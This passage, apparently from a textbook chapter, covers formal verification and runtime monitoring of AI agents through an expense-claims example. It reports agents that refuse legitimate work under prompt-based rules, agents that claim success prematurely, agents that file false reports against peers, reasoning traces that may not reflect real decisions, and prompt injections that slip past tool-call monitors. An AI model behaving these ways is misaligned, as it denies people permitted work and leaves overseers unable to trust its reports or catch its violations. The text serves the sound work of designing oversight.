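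*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to check the protocols through which agents pay for goods and services. Tamarin checks only the properties that people state explicitly, so someone has to think of each one. The researchers therefore derive each property from the protocol's own specification, schemas and official examples. If a counterexample suggests a new property, they do not accept the same counterexample as evidence that the protocol violates it. This guards against inventing a requirement to fit a fault they have already found.

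A proof about the protocol also covers only participants who follow it. If the agent pays first and asks for approval afterwards, the money has already been spent, even though the proof is correct. The company must either monitor whether the agent follows the protocol or make it technically impossible for the agent to break it.

### What an observer can check in a message

Checking whether a message breaks a rule can be harder than observing a payment, because the answer can depend on what the message means. In the 1990s, several groups were designing languages that would let agents from different makers exchange messages. A typical rule allowed an agent to send an "inform" message only if it believed the content. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) called for definitions of meaning that would let an independent observer determine whether an agent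 conformed to them.

The existing languages did not meet this demand. Wooldridge's follow-up paper, *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), defined the problem as determining whether a given program respects a given language's rules of meaning whenever it communicates. The standard proposed by FIPA, a body that promoted agent technology, expressed those rules in terms of beliefs and intentions. Nobody knew how to attribute such mental states to an ordinary program, so nobody could check whether a program followed the rules.

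Munindar Singh, whose work on norms appeared earlier, made a similar diagnosis in 1998 and proposed a more radical cure. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A common language is useless without a test of compliance. When an exchange between two companies' agents breaks down, someone must be able to establish which agent broke the rules.
2. The languages of the time defined correct use by the sender's beliefs and intentions.
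3. An outsider cannot determine these from an agent's design and surroundings. Most programs contain nothing labelled "belief", and two programs with identical lists of beliefs may act differently because the rest of their code differs.
4. Under such definitions, therefore, no outsider can establish a breach. Compliance comes to depend on how the designer describes the program.
5. Public acts are observable, and conventions can give them a meaning that does not depend on anyone's private state. A successful bidder at an auction owes the price even if they never intended to pay.
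6. The language should therefore define messages by the commitments they create. Observers can then test an agent by comparing what it said with what it did.

On this view, even sincerity can be judged from public behaviour. Singh suggested a rule that a seller must quote the same price to everyone who asks within a certain period. Anyone can check this by collecting the quotes, so the seller's software can remain a trade secret. In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh developed the idea into a way of testing agents without knowing their internal design.

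Wooldridge disagreed with the step from the fourth premise to the sixth. He thought that a language could keep a rule about the sender's internal state, provided that the state had an exact definition in terms of the program. He replaced belief with *knowledge* in a technical sense. At any moment the whole system is in some global state *g*, and agent *i* has access only to its own part of it, its local state *s<sub>i</sub>*. The definition is:

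*i* knows φ in *g* if and only if φ is true in every possible state *g′* in which *s<sub>i</sub>* is the same as in *g*.

Suppose the expenses agent tells Clara, "Tom has approved your claim". Its memory contains an approval from Tom's account. If Tom's assistant also has his password, the agent's memory could be the same even if Tom had approved nothing. The agent therefore doesn't know that Tom has approved, and its message breaks Wooldridge's rule, even if Tom did approve. To check a program against such a rule, one derives a logical formula describing every possible run of the system and then tries to prove the rule from it.

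This lets someone check what messages mean, but only if they have the code of every program involved. Wooldridge said that the method was for software agents and did not cover human speech. In terms of the table above, his solution requires a proof about the agent, whereas Singh's works by observation. In an office, some of the participants are people and the supplier will not share its model, so Singh's approach is more likely to work.

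His approach works very well when everyone can consult the same facts. *G2CP* (2026) is a protocol for agents that share a graph database. When one agent reports data to another, it commits itself to the claim that the data are in the graph, and the recipient checks this by repeating the query. But Clara has no comparable way to check the statement "you will be paid on Friday" before Friday.

### Reasoning on display

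Many agents built on language models now write out their reasoning before they act, and the company can store it. Before posting the reminder in the team's channel, the expenses agent might have written: "Tom has not replied. The deadline is close. The channel is the quickest way to reach him." A reader could easily think this shows the agent's beliefs, so language models seem at first to refute Singh's third premise.

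But the reasoning is more text from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the decision. The model may have posted in the channel mainly because reminders in its training data often appeared in channels. A checker can investigate by rerunning the case with the deadline a week away. If the agent still posts in the channel, the deadline was probably not the deciding factor, whatever the agent wrote. This test requires access to the agent and repeated trials, so an outside observer such as Clara cannot do it. The written reasoning can be a useful clue, for example if the agent writes that it intends to break a rule. But it does not give the checker the access to internals that a proof requires, and the checker still cannot tell whether the agent follows a rule that it must believe what it tells people.

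The fifth premise is also doubtful. Auction houses have a settled convention about what a bid means, and Singh expected designers to publish similar conventions for their agents' messages, but office chat has few of them. If the agent writes to Clara, "I'll get this sorted today", she may take it as a promise that the money will arrive that day, while the finance department takes it as a promise to chase Tom. If the money does not arrive, two honest observers reading the same message will disagree about whether the agent broke a commitment. When the company can't settle such a case by a convention that both sides knew, it should log the commitment as disputed and not let a monitor choose one reading.

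Defining everything by public acts also leads to awkward results when someone makes a mistake. Singh's paper on consent describes competing intuitions about whether consent is a mental act or an act of communication. It is hard to see how a purely mental act could give anyone else a new right without being communicated, but if consent is only communication, it is hard to explain how to treat a mistake in communicating it. In the earlier example, Tom's phone cut 620 euros down to 62. An observer would see a valid approval and report that the agent kept W2, yet most people would let Tom withdraw the approval because of what he thought he was approving. No record of his public acts shows what he thought, so the company needs a way for him to report it.

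Statements of fact are easier to verify than promises, provided the evidence does not come from the agent itself. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, sorts claims into three groups. A claim is *proven* only by records that another party wrote. It is *failed* if it is malformed or if the evidence contradicts it. Otherwise it is *unproven*, for instance because the only evidence is the agent's word or because the records show less than the agent claimed.

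Suppose the expenses agent reports that it reminded Tom privately. A chat server record of a message delivered to Tom alone would prove this. If the only reminder was a post in the team's channel, a record of that post would contradict the claim. The claim would be unproven if the server recorded only an attempt to send something, or if the only evidence was the agent's own summary. In the protocol's tests, all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's report came out as unproven. The "unproven" category matters for fairness, because a missing record does not prove that the agent lied. However, the protocol does not make an agent honest, and an agent that an attacker has taken over can still request anything its permissions allow.

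*Task-State Governance* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that operate ordinary software through its screens. Such agents often report success too early, so the design never lets them certify their own tasks as complete. A separate checker looks at fresh screenshots for evidence that the intended change happened and that protected fields still show the same values. The designers withhold the agent's reasoning from this checker. That seems right for checking whether Clara's claim was paid, because the checker needs the payment record, and a persuasive account of why the payment must have gone through could only mislead it.

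### Proof without a model of Tom

A general objection is that nobody can prove how a system will behave when it includes people as well as an agent. A proof concerns a mathematical description of the system, and nobody can completely describe what people such as Tom and Clara will do. A related worry applies even to machines. Chance and colleagues report that some researchers think the proof required at design time is intractable for complex and highly automated systems, and that some checking has to happen while the system runs.

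The objection wrongly assumes that a proof must predict what people do. An engineer can allow for Tom doing anything the system lets him do: approve, refuse, ignore the request, or press the button twice by accident. If the payment code always checks for a recorded approval before it releases more than 500 euros, no such payment goes out without one, whatever Tom does. This is regimentation again, and it works only for actions the software controls. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues) gives the example of a bank, which can build its software so that an account is never overdrawn but can only tell a customer not to write a cheque for more than the account contains.

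W1 is more like the cheque, because an answer to a large claim depends on Tom. Here a guarantee can be *conditional*. Let *A* be the assumption that the manager decides within one working day of the request, and *G* the result that the employee has an answer within two working days of a complete claim. The engineer proves that *G* holds in every possible run of the system in which *A* holds. The proof might add up the longest possible times: an hour for the agent to send the request, a day for the manager to decide, and an hour for the agent to pass on the decision.

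The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on how often its assumption is true. Suppose that 100 of 400 claims need a manager, and that managers decide on 80 of these in time. The guarantee then covers those 80. If the agent alone can answer the other 300 within two days, the guarantee covers them too, which brings the total to 95 percent. It does not cover the remaining 20 claims, including Clara's, and the employees who made those claims are the ones who most need some assurance.

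A conditional guarantee can also become easier to satisfy when the agent behaves badly. Suppose the agent sends its requests as long messages at the end of the day, and managers stop reading them. The assumption *A*, that managers decide in time, then fails more often, but the guarantee remains true because it covers only cases where *A* holds. If *A* never holds, the proof is still valid but useless. So the company should also require the agent to help make *A* true, for example by sending short requests promptly and writing to the deputy when a manager is on leave. It should then measure how often managers decide in time.

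The other reply to the objection is to restrict the guarantee to the agent's own choices. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) argues that the most important thing to establish is that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. The engineer checks the agent's choices given its beliefs, and does not have to model the real world. Michael Fisher described the same approach in a talk summarised by Belle and colleagues. His agents have explicit beliefs and intentions, so engineers can see the reasons for a decision and prove whether the agent will ever choose to do something "bad".

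For the expenses agent, such a guarantee might be that it never shows a claim to anyone it believes has no role in approving it. This is useful, but the agent's beliefs may be false. If the staff directory still lists Tom's predecessor as Clara's manager, the agent will send her claim to the wrong person without violating the guarantee. The engineer must also define "bad" in terms of things the agent represents. Tom's embarrassment is harder to represent than recipients or approvals, so the engineer would need a proxy, such as the number of people who receive a reminder.

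A language model is also harder to verify because it has no explicit list of beliefs from which a proof could start. Fisher favours hybrid systems, which combine different kinds of AI. The company could use a modest version of that idea by placing a small conventional program between the model and the outside world, with its own record of who may approve each claim and who may see it. An engineer can prove that this program never releases a payment or a claim form unless its records allow it, whatever the model proposes. The proof does not cover a chat message that reveals the claim in passing, unless the program can recognise such a message.

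### What trust needs besides verification

Winikoff (2018), in *Towards Trusting Autonomous Systems*, proposes three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system. Cranefield and Oren summarise them as a social framework for recourse, the system's ability to explain a decision that has negative consequences for the user, and verification and validation to give assurance that its key behavioural properties hold. Winikoff calls all three necessary, so a strong proof would not make up for a lack of recourse. His paper is a research agenda and does not test whether people do, or should, trust systems that meet these conditions.

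The 20 claims outside the conditional guarantee show why recourse belongs on the list. Clara needs someone who can approve her claim in Tom's absence or pay her an advance. Recourse in Winikoff's sense is broader than legal action, so a phone number in the finance department might be enough. An explanation would help her use it. If the agent tells her that her claim is waiting for Tom's decision, and the accounting system's records confirm this, she knows what to ask for. An explanation taken from the model's written reasoning would be less reliable, for the reasons given above.

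A popular version of the argument, The Conversation's *How to make robots that we can trust*, gives a slightly different list, with human values in place of verification and validation. Its example is a system that looks after an elderly person who wants to go for a walk but should not leave the house alone for safety reasons. The system could let the person go, stop them, or inform a carer or relative, though privacy may limit whom it can tell. An engineer might well be able to prove that the system always informs the person's daughter, but the person may not want her to know.

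## Proof before deployment and monitoring in operation

Before an agent is deployed, an engineer can search a model of it for ways it could break a rule. The result holds only as far as the model resembles the agent. Once the agent is in use, a program can check what happens against the rule.

### Searching every path

*Model checking* tests whether a model of a system satisfies a property. The model lists the states the system can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. The property is a statement about the system's possible runs, such as "no run contains a payment above 500 euros without an earlier approval". A program called a model checker starts at the initial state and follows every available action from each state it reaches, until it finds no new states. If some run breaks the property, the checker prints that run, called a *counterexample*. If the search ends without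 one, the property holds for runs of any length, because a longer run can only return to states the checker has already examined.

Suppose an engineer models how the expenses agent handles one claim. Small claims go straight to "ready to pay", and large ones wait for a manager. Claimants may correct the amount until the agent pays. A model checker would find this run:

1. Clara submits a claim for 450 euros.
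2. The agent marks it ready to pay.
3. Clara corrects the amount to 620 euros.
4. The agent pays 620 euros.

This breaks W2, the rule on approvals. Someone testing the agent by hand might never try a correction at that moment, but the checker tries every action in every state. Sending a corrected claim back to the start fixes this.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of claims. If one claim can be in five states, ten claims can be in 5<sup>10</sup>, or almost ten million. Engineers therefore leave out whatever they think cannot affect the property, and the result depends on their being right.

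### The robot that finished its errand first

The SLEEC method, whose "when … then … unless" rules appeared earlier, ends with a check of this kind. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate it with their care robot. Engineers draw the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events, in which an event called *tock* marks each unit of time. The rules also translate into tock-CSP, so a checker can determine whether every sequence of events the design allows respects them.

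The comparison treats facts the robot looks up differently from actions it takes. A rule that applies above a certain temperature does not require the designers to install a thermometer, because the robot may be able to get the temperature from another device. Similarly, an agent must find out when a manager is on leave, but the rules do not specify how.

One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. In the illustration, the engineers have inadvertently let the robot give priority to its current task. The checker returns a counterexample in which the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal when the person falls. From that moment the trace reads:

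```
HumanOnFloor, tock, tock, tock, AbandonFetchingIngredients,
tock, tock, humanAssents.true, CallEmergencySupport
```

Each tock is a minute. The robot takes three minutes to abandon its errand and two more to establish that the person assents, so it makes the call after five minutes. The person wanted help, so the exception does not excuse the delay. The engineers can also use the trace to decide where to look, since most of the lost time comes before the robot drops the ingredients.

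Once a design passes, existing tools can translate the diagram into code, which leaves fewer ways for the program to differ from the model. But the proof starts from the event `HumanOnFloor`. If the camera mistakes the person for a rug, the event never occurs, so the robot does nothing and still complies with the rule.

### Can one participant force an outcome?

Some questions about an organisation concern what its members can bring about. For example, can Tom keep Clara from being paid, whatever everyone else does? Alternating-time temporal logic expresses this as ⟨⟨Tom⟩⟩ G ¬paid. The double brackets mean that Tom has a strategy that works regardless of the others' choices, G means "always", and ¬ means "not". Under W2 the formula is true for a large claim, because Tom can prevent payment by doing nothing. If a deputy may also approve the claim, the formula becomes false.

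Kurpiewski and colleagues used STV, a model checker for such questions, on the network of personal AI valets described in the first section. Each valet in their model gathers data, trains on it, and passes the result around a ring. The model represents the amount of data as one of three levels (too little, enough or too much) and the quality of the training as a small whole number. A valet that accepts its neighbour's result takes on the higher of the two qualities. They added an intruder to this network. In one version, the intruder intercepts results and passes them to other valets. In another, it takes a place in the ring and lies about the quality of what it shares.

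One formula states that the intruder can keep every honest valet at or below a given quality, and another states that it can do this to at least one. In all the cases that STV could finish, the first was false and the second was true. The paper's discussion attaches its conclusions to the wrong formulas. It also overstates the result by saying that the design guarantees at least one good valet. The first result means only that, whatever the intruder does, there is some run in which an honest valet exceeds the given quality. In other runs, every honest valet may still be at or below it.

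Even this simplified network was hard to check. With three valets and a lying intruder, the model had 79,806 states. With five valets it had about 94 million, and each question took more than seven hours on a server with 96 processors and almost a terabyte of memory. With six, checking exceeded the eight-hour limit. Exact checking was infeasible, so the researchers used an approximation that can fail to give an answer, although it gave one in every case that finished.

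The model contains no people. It leaves out the valets' owners, the content of their data, the learning algorithm and the explanations that the project wants people to understand. The results therefore concern sabotage of a sharing protocol, and Kurpiewski and colleagues call them preliminary.

### Why a language model does not fit

An engineer cannot simply add a language model to such a network. A model checker needs a list of states and the actions that can follow each one, but what a language model writes next depends on all the text before it. A message of 100 tokens (the word fragments these models write in), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10<sup>500</sup> forms. Most of these are gibberish, but few are impossible, so a complete list of possible actions would include violations of every rule.

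Sorting messages into a few kinds, such as "private reminder" and "public reminder", makes the list manageable. The engineer would then have to show that the language model writes a public reminder only under known conditions, and there is no established way to do that. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes verifying a whole system that contains a large language model before use as currently impractical. It recommends monitoring in addition to proof.

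Engineers can still prove things about a conventional program placed between the language model and the outside world, as the previous section described. *Tether* (2026) does this for the policies that such a program enforces. The policy's author states a condition that must always hold, such as that secret data never enter the text the agent works from. The system then tries to prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proof uses induction to show that the condition holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it, so it holds after any number of actions. If the policy has a gap, some finite sequence of permitted actions breaks the condition. A language model writes the proofs, which is harmless because Lean rejects faulty ones. *Tether* proved seven such conditions for the policy in its experiments. The proofs don't cover the quality of permitted actions,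 so an agent behind a proven policy could still be rude to someone.

### A monitor for two rules

Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018), in *Monitoring norms*, define norm monitoring as determining whether an individual is adhering to a set of norms. For W1 (answer within two working days) and W2 (no payment above 500 euros without a manager's approval), a few lines are enough:

```
when a claim is complete:    deadline := now + 2 working days
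when a manager approves:     approved := yes
when the agent answers:      if now <= deadline, report "W1 kept"
when the deadline passes:    if no answer yet, report "W1 broken"
when the agent pays:         if amount > 500 and not approved,
                             report "W2 broken"
```

Suppose the monitor receives these events:

| Time | Event | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Clara completes a claim for 620 euros | W1 pending until Wed 09:00 |
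| Mon 10:00 | Ravi completes a claim for 80 euros | W1 pending until Wed 10:00 |
| Mon 10:05 | The agent pays Ravi and tells him | W1 kept |
| Tue 15:00 | Ines completes a claim for 540 euros | W1 pending until Thu 15:00 |
| Tue 16:00 | The agent pays Ines but does not tell her | W2 broken |
| Wed 09:00 | Clara's deadline passes | W1 broken |
| Wed 11:00 | Tom approves Clara's claim | |
| Wed 11:05 | The agent pays Clara and tells her | |
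| Wed 12:00 | The log ends | W1 still pending for Ines |

The violation on Wednesday morning is that something did not happen, so the monitor needs a clock as well as a log to detect it. The payment to Clara complies with W2, but her answer is still late. If a manager approves Ines's claim on Thursday, Tuesday's violation will still stand, because W2 requires the approval to come first. If Ines had split her claim into two of 270 euros each, the monitor would have reported nothing.

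### What a finite log can settle

Every log is finite, so what it can prove depends on the norm. A log can prove that the agent has broken W2, and no later event can change that, but it can't prove that the agent will always keep W2, because the next payment might break it. For W1, once a claim's deadline has passed, the log shows whether the agent kept the norm for that claim.

A norm without a deadline is harder to judge. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, discuss the rule that an agent must send a confirmation after each refund. The confirmation could always be the next event, so a monitor cannot establish a breach from the log while the session continues. Their system, ContrAgent, reminds the agent of any open duties when the session ends and counts those it still leaves undone as failures. The expenses agent may run for years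 without a natural end to its session. If it tells Clara "I'll look into it", the company will have to set a deadline before a monitor can report a breach.

Other norms concern many claims together. To check whether the agent makes the cleaners wait longer than office staff, the monitor has to compare average waiting times. Simple temporal logic cannot do this without an extension for arithmetic, as *SoK* points out for rates over a period. Detecting a pattern also takes time. In simulated networks of learning agents, some of them hostile, the system in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) took a median of 71 time steps to detect norm violations.

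### Who watches, and what they can observe

Dastani and colleagues distinguish monitors that assess an agent's conduct from outside from those that need access to its internal state because the norm concerns how the agent deliberates. One central monitor may observe everything, or several may each observe a part and share their findings. Using several avoids a single point of failure but takes time and coordination. Members of a group can also monitor one another, as Tom's colleagues already do for U1, the custom of raising late approvals privately. However, an agent that monitors others may have a conflict of interest if an accurate report would hinder its own task.

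A monitor is *partial* if it cannot tell certain courses of events apart. If a manager approves a claim by telephone and nobody records the call, the log is the same as if no one had approved it, so the monitor will report W2 as broken in both cases. According to Dastani and colleagues, the company can remedy this by collecting more information, for instance with a form for telephone approvals, or by weakening the norm until the monitor can detect every breach.

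Even a correct report does not establish who is to blame. Clara's answer was late on Wednesday because Tom had not decided. ContrAgent separates what the agent must do from what it may assume about its surroundings, much like the conditional guarantees discussed earlier. If the company writes W1 with the assumption that managers decide within a day, the monitor can report that the assumption failed without attributing the delay to the agent.

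### From reporting to blocking

In 2018, Dastani and colleagues found that most designs for norm-governed agent systems treated the monitor as an abstract component that hardly anyone built. Since then, agents that call software tools have created a demand for monitors, and many newer monitors can stop an action before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing the rules that such monitors enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For W2, the trigger is a payment, the condition is that it exceeds 500 euros without an approval, and the enforcement step is to ask a manager. The agent violates W1 by doing nothing, so there is no action to block, and a monitor can only warn someone as the deadline approaches.

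Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and health care. Some tasks are permissible under the written procedure and others are not. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, the average results were:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
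| Second language model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer largely by making it refuse legitimate work. When a task had ten or more rules, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18 percent of the permitted tasks, compared with at least 77 percent with ContrAgent. When the researchers replayed recorded runs from 23 models, fewer than 1 percent of safe runs triggered a false alarm for 19 models, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5 percent. The benchmark suits the method because its procedures are already explicit and someone only has to translate them. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

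A monitor can also reveal that an agent broke rules while reaching a good result. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7, also from 2025, reached the correct final state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field, but it never completed all four attempts at a task without breaking a procedural rule.

How a monitor responds to a violation also matters. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses in seven language models that had to follow set procedures with simple arithmetic tools. The first response blocks the action and warns the agent, but allows the action if the agent insists. This improved compliance in five models. The second ends the run after three violations of the same rule. In three models, this led to lower compliance than either warnings or no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 0.60 out of 1 without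 enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced endings, which left it no chance to recover from its mistakes.

Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping a procedure halfway can cause harm. If a monitor halts the expenses agent after it has paid Clara but before it has marked her claim as paid, the next run may pay her again. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a better outcome where a permitted alternative was available. In its simulations, enforcement reduced violations from 77 percent to zero, and 80.5 percent of the episodes with a refusal still ended in a permitted delivery.

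Rules that are harmless individually can together block many of an agent's actions. *MetaAct* (2026) combined increasing numbers of verified rules for agents in simulated physical environments. The software accepted every combination, including one with about 33 rules, but the share of actions it blocked rose from 35 percent to 45 percent, and to 51 percent where the rules covered overlapping situations. A company that adds a rule after every complaint should therefore track how much ordinary work its monitor stops.

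### What the monitor cannot recognise

A payment reaches the monitor as a tool call with an amount, whereas a promise or a careless disclosure reaches it as ordinary text. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from recorded runs that a monitor's value depends as much on what the record contains as on what the monitor's rule language can express. ContrAgent's failures support this. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and other data, 82 percent of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some of these worked through the agent's written reply, which a monitor of tool calls does not cover.

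Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested a monitor that checks four duties under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One is the duty to have consent where consent is the legal basis for using someone's data. The monitor records consent only when the person gives it through the application's own procedure, so writing "I already agreed yesterday" in the chat does not count. The monitor also keeps a record of earlier events. Filters that check one message at a time missed nearly all the consent violations because the messages looked harmless on their own.

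When the monitor correctly recognised the personal data in every event, it caught every violation by four test agents and raised no false alarms. The researchers then introduced recognition errors without changing the logic of the rules. When the monitor overlooked 10 percent of the data categories, it missed up to 12 percent of violations. When it wrongly added categories at the same rate, false alarms rose to as much as 16 percent. A monitor for W3, the rule against showing claims to others, would also miss violations or raise false alarms if it failed to recognise claims correctly.

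### When agents report one another

Colleagues notice things that tool calls don't record, so a company might let its agents report each other's misconduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three simulated environments. Marketing agents competed for votes on their posts, chatbots competed to give the better answer, and fishing agents shared a lake that they could empty. Half of the agents were meant to follow the norms and half were bad. One kind of bad agent was a model trained on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. The other three kinds were given prompts that ranged from "win at all costs" to explicit instructions to abuse the reporting system. The three environments and four kinds of bad agent made 12 settings, each run eight times for up to 15 rounds.

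At first, any report led to the accused agent's immediate removal. The bad agents soon filed false reports against competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents that had received only the unrelated harmful training did this without being instructed to, and compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as offenders. In the fishing simulation, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offenders, presumably because other agents' overfishing reduced its own catch.

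Ye and Steinhardt compared this mechanism, which they call Naive, with four others:

- **Checked:** a small language model examines each report, and only a confirmed report leads to removal.
- **Backfire:** the same check applies, but a rejected report leads to the removal of the reporter.
- **RepVote:** each reporter has a reputation, and the check takes place only when the reputations of those who have reported an agent add up to a threshold.
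- **EscRepVote:** reputation works as in RepVote, but each further false report costs more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). A newcomer starts at 2/3, just enough to trigger a check, and falls to 1/2 after one false report and 2/5 after two. An agent can keep a tolerable reputation indefinitely by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*). With *k* = 3, one false report lowers a newcomer's reputation to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6.

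The researchers scored how well each mechanism removed offenders while sparing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Mechanism | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 1.77 | 4.47 |

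Checking reports helped in 11 of the 12 settings and made no visible difference in the other. Backfire did best against agents instructed to flood the system with false reports, but it also removed honest agents for a single mistake. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safest choice when the kind of misconduct is unknown.

During the simulation, the checker received only the accused agent's recent actions, the norms and the reporter's reason. A larger model, which also received the agents' written reasoning, later judged which agents had violated a norm. Ye and Steinhardt withheld the reasoning from the checker because a platform can inspect what agents post but would not normally have their private reasoning. Because the two models also differed greatly in size, the experiment cannot show how much the reasoning contributed to the difference in their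 judgments. The larger model's judgments matched those of a stronger model for 81 to 89 percent of agents. It missed violations more often than it wrongly found them, so some reports counted as false may have been true.

The company could read its own agent's reasoning about the reminder to Tom and check for signs that it considered a private message, although that text may not reflect what drove the decision. The company has no comparable record for an employee whom the agent reports. The simulations also contained no employees, and half of the agents were designed to misbehave. Violations are much rarer in a well-run office, so an alarm there is more likely to be false.

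### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 interactions, of which 1 percent violate a norm. It detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of proper interactions. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 violations and 495 of the 9,900 proper interactions. The company receives 585 flags, and only 90 of them, about 15 percent, point to actual violations.

In general, if *p* is the share of interactions that violate the norm, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is *pd*/(*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*). If violations made up 10 percent of interactions, 67 percent of the flags would be real. With violations still at 1 percent, reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5 percent would make about 65 percent of the flags real. A monitor for W2 can do much better than this, because it compares an amount with a recorded approval. A false-alarm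 rate of 5 percent is more plausible for norms that depend on interpreting a message, such as W3 or U1.

False alarms add up for each employee. Someone who has 60 proper interactions with the agent in a year could expect three false flags, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 95 percent. A manager who treats each flag as a mark against someone will therefore suspect nearly everyone, especially those who submit many claims. An employee may also have to disprove an accusation months later, which is possible only if the company has kept the evidence.

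A monitor that wrongly restricts an agent harms people, even though the agent itself has no reputation to lose. If each flag blocks an action, the monitor stops 495 proper answers, payments or requests. If the company withdraws a permission after three flags, a sound agent will soon lose its access and the clerks will have to do its work. Alqithami writes that in safety-critical fields an unwarranted intervention can be nearly as harmful as doing nothing.

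A second check can remove most of the false flags if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it has the same error rates but its errors are independent. It confirms 81 of the 90 real flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 76 percent of the confirmed flags are real. However, the company now catches 81 violations instead of 90.

A second check loses most of its benefit if it relies on the same faulty record as the first. Suppose half of the false alarms occur because the log omits approvals given by telephone. A second program that reads the same log will confirm all of those, and only about 24 percent of the confirmed flags will be real. The second check should therefore use other evidence, and asking the manager may be enough. Asking about 585 flags at five minutes each would take about 49 hours, far less than reviewing all 10,000 interactions.

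The company can also respond to an unconfirmed flag in a way that is easy to undo. Holding a payment of 620 euros for an hour while someone phones Tom does little harm if the flag is false. Writing to Clara that her claim looks irregular does more harm, and the company can wait for the second check before sending that letter.

Checking the flags will not find the ten violations that the monitor missed, which are among the 9,415 interactions without a flag. A random sample of 500 unflagged interactions would contain, on average, about half a violation. The company is more likely to learn of these violations from the people affected, as it did when Tom complained.

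## Records, accounts and human review

The company can answer a complaint about its agent only from the records it has kept. For the reminder about Clara's claim, five kinds of record matter:

| What to keep | For the reminder | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Events | The request to Tom on Monday, the post on Tuesday afternoon | The chat server |
| Information available | The claim, the deadline, whatever the agent read about Tom's absences | A copy of the text the model received |
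| Options considered | A private message, a message to Tom's deputy, waiting | The agent's permissions at that moment |
| Authority relied on | The instruction to chase late approvals, as then worded | Dated versions of the prompt |
| Results | Who saw the post, when Tom approved, when Clara was paid | The chat server and the accounting system |

The information available to the agent is the easiest thing to overlook. If Tom later deletes an absence from his calendar, nobody can tell whether the agent could have known about it unless the company kept a copy of what the agent read. The agent's permissions are better evidence of its options than its written reasoning, and they show that it could have written to Tom privately.

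### From a trace to an account

A task's *trace* is the full record of its events, messages and decisions. The trace of a single claim may have hundreds of entries, including one for every document the agent opened. Tom wants to know why the agent named him in front of his team, but he would have to work that out from the trace himself.

The political scientist Andreas Schedler, whom Cranefield and Oren cite, pointed out that "account" can mean a financial account, which contains detailed information arranged according to fixed standards, or a narrative account, which explains or excuses questionable conduct. A trace resembles a financial account, but Tom needs something closer to a narrative one. The agent could explain in four sentences that it asked for approval on Monday and received no reply, that the deadline was Wednesday morning, that its instructions did not restrict where it could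 post reminders, and that it could have written to Tom privately but did not.

If the agent writes this account, it also chooses what to leave out. Without the last sentence, the account would still be accurate, but Tom would learn much less from it. The company can reduce this problem by linking each statement to the entries that support it and letting someone acting for Tom search the rest of the trace.

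### Accounts from a chain of tasks

Giving an account is harder when several parties each did part of the work. *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bakery. A customer who has ordered bread may ask the owner about it, but one employee kneads the dough, another heats the oven and bakes, and a third sells the loaf. The owner can give a sound account only if the employees must account to the owner.

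The method first breaks the task into steps and makes someone responsible for each. It then adds agreements about who may ask whom to account for which part, and from what point. These agreements must form a tree in which every branch ends with a party that accounts for a step it was responsible for.

Suppose two agents handle the company's expense claims. An intake agent reads the invoices and records the total, Tom approves it, and then a payment agent releases the money. The auditor may question Tom about the whole claim, because the money comes from his budget, and Tom may question each agent about its own step.

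Ravi has stayed at a hotel for 290 euros. The invoice lists the charge of 290 euros and, below it, his card payment of 290 euros. The intake agent adds the two and records 580. Tom approves 580 euros and the payment agent pays it. A month later the auditor notices the amount, and the accounts come together like this:

1. The auditor asks Tom for an account of the claim.
2. Tom accounts for his own step. He saw a total of 580 euros and did not open the invoice.
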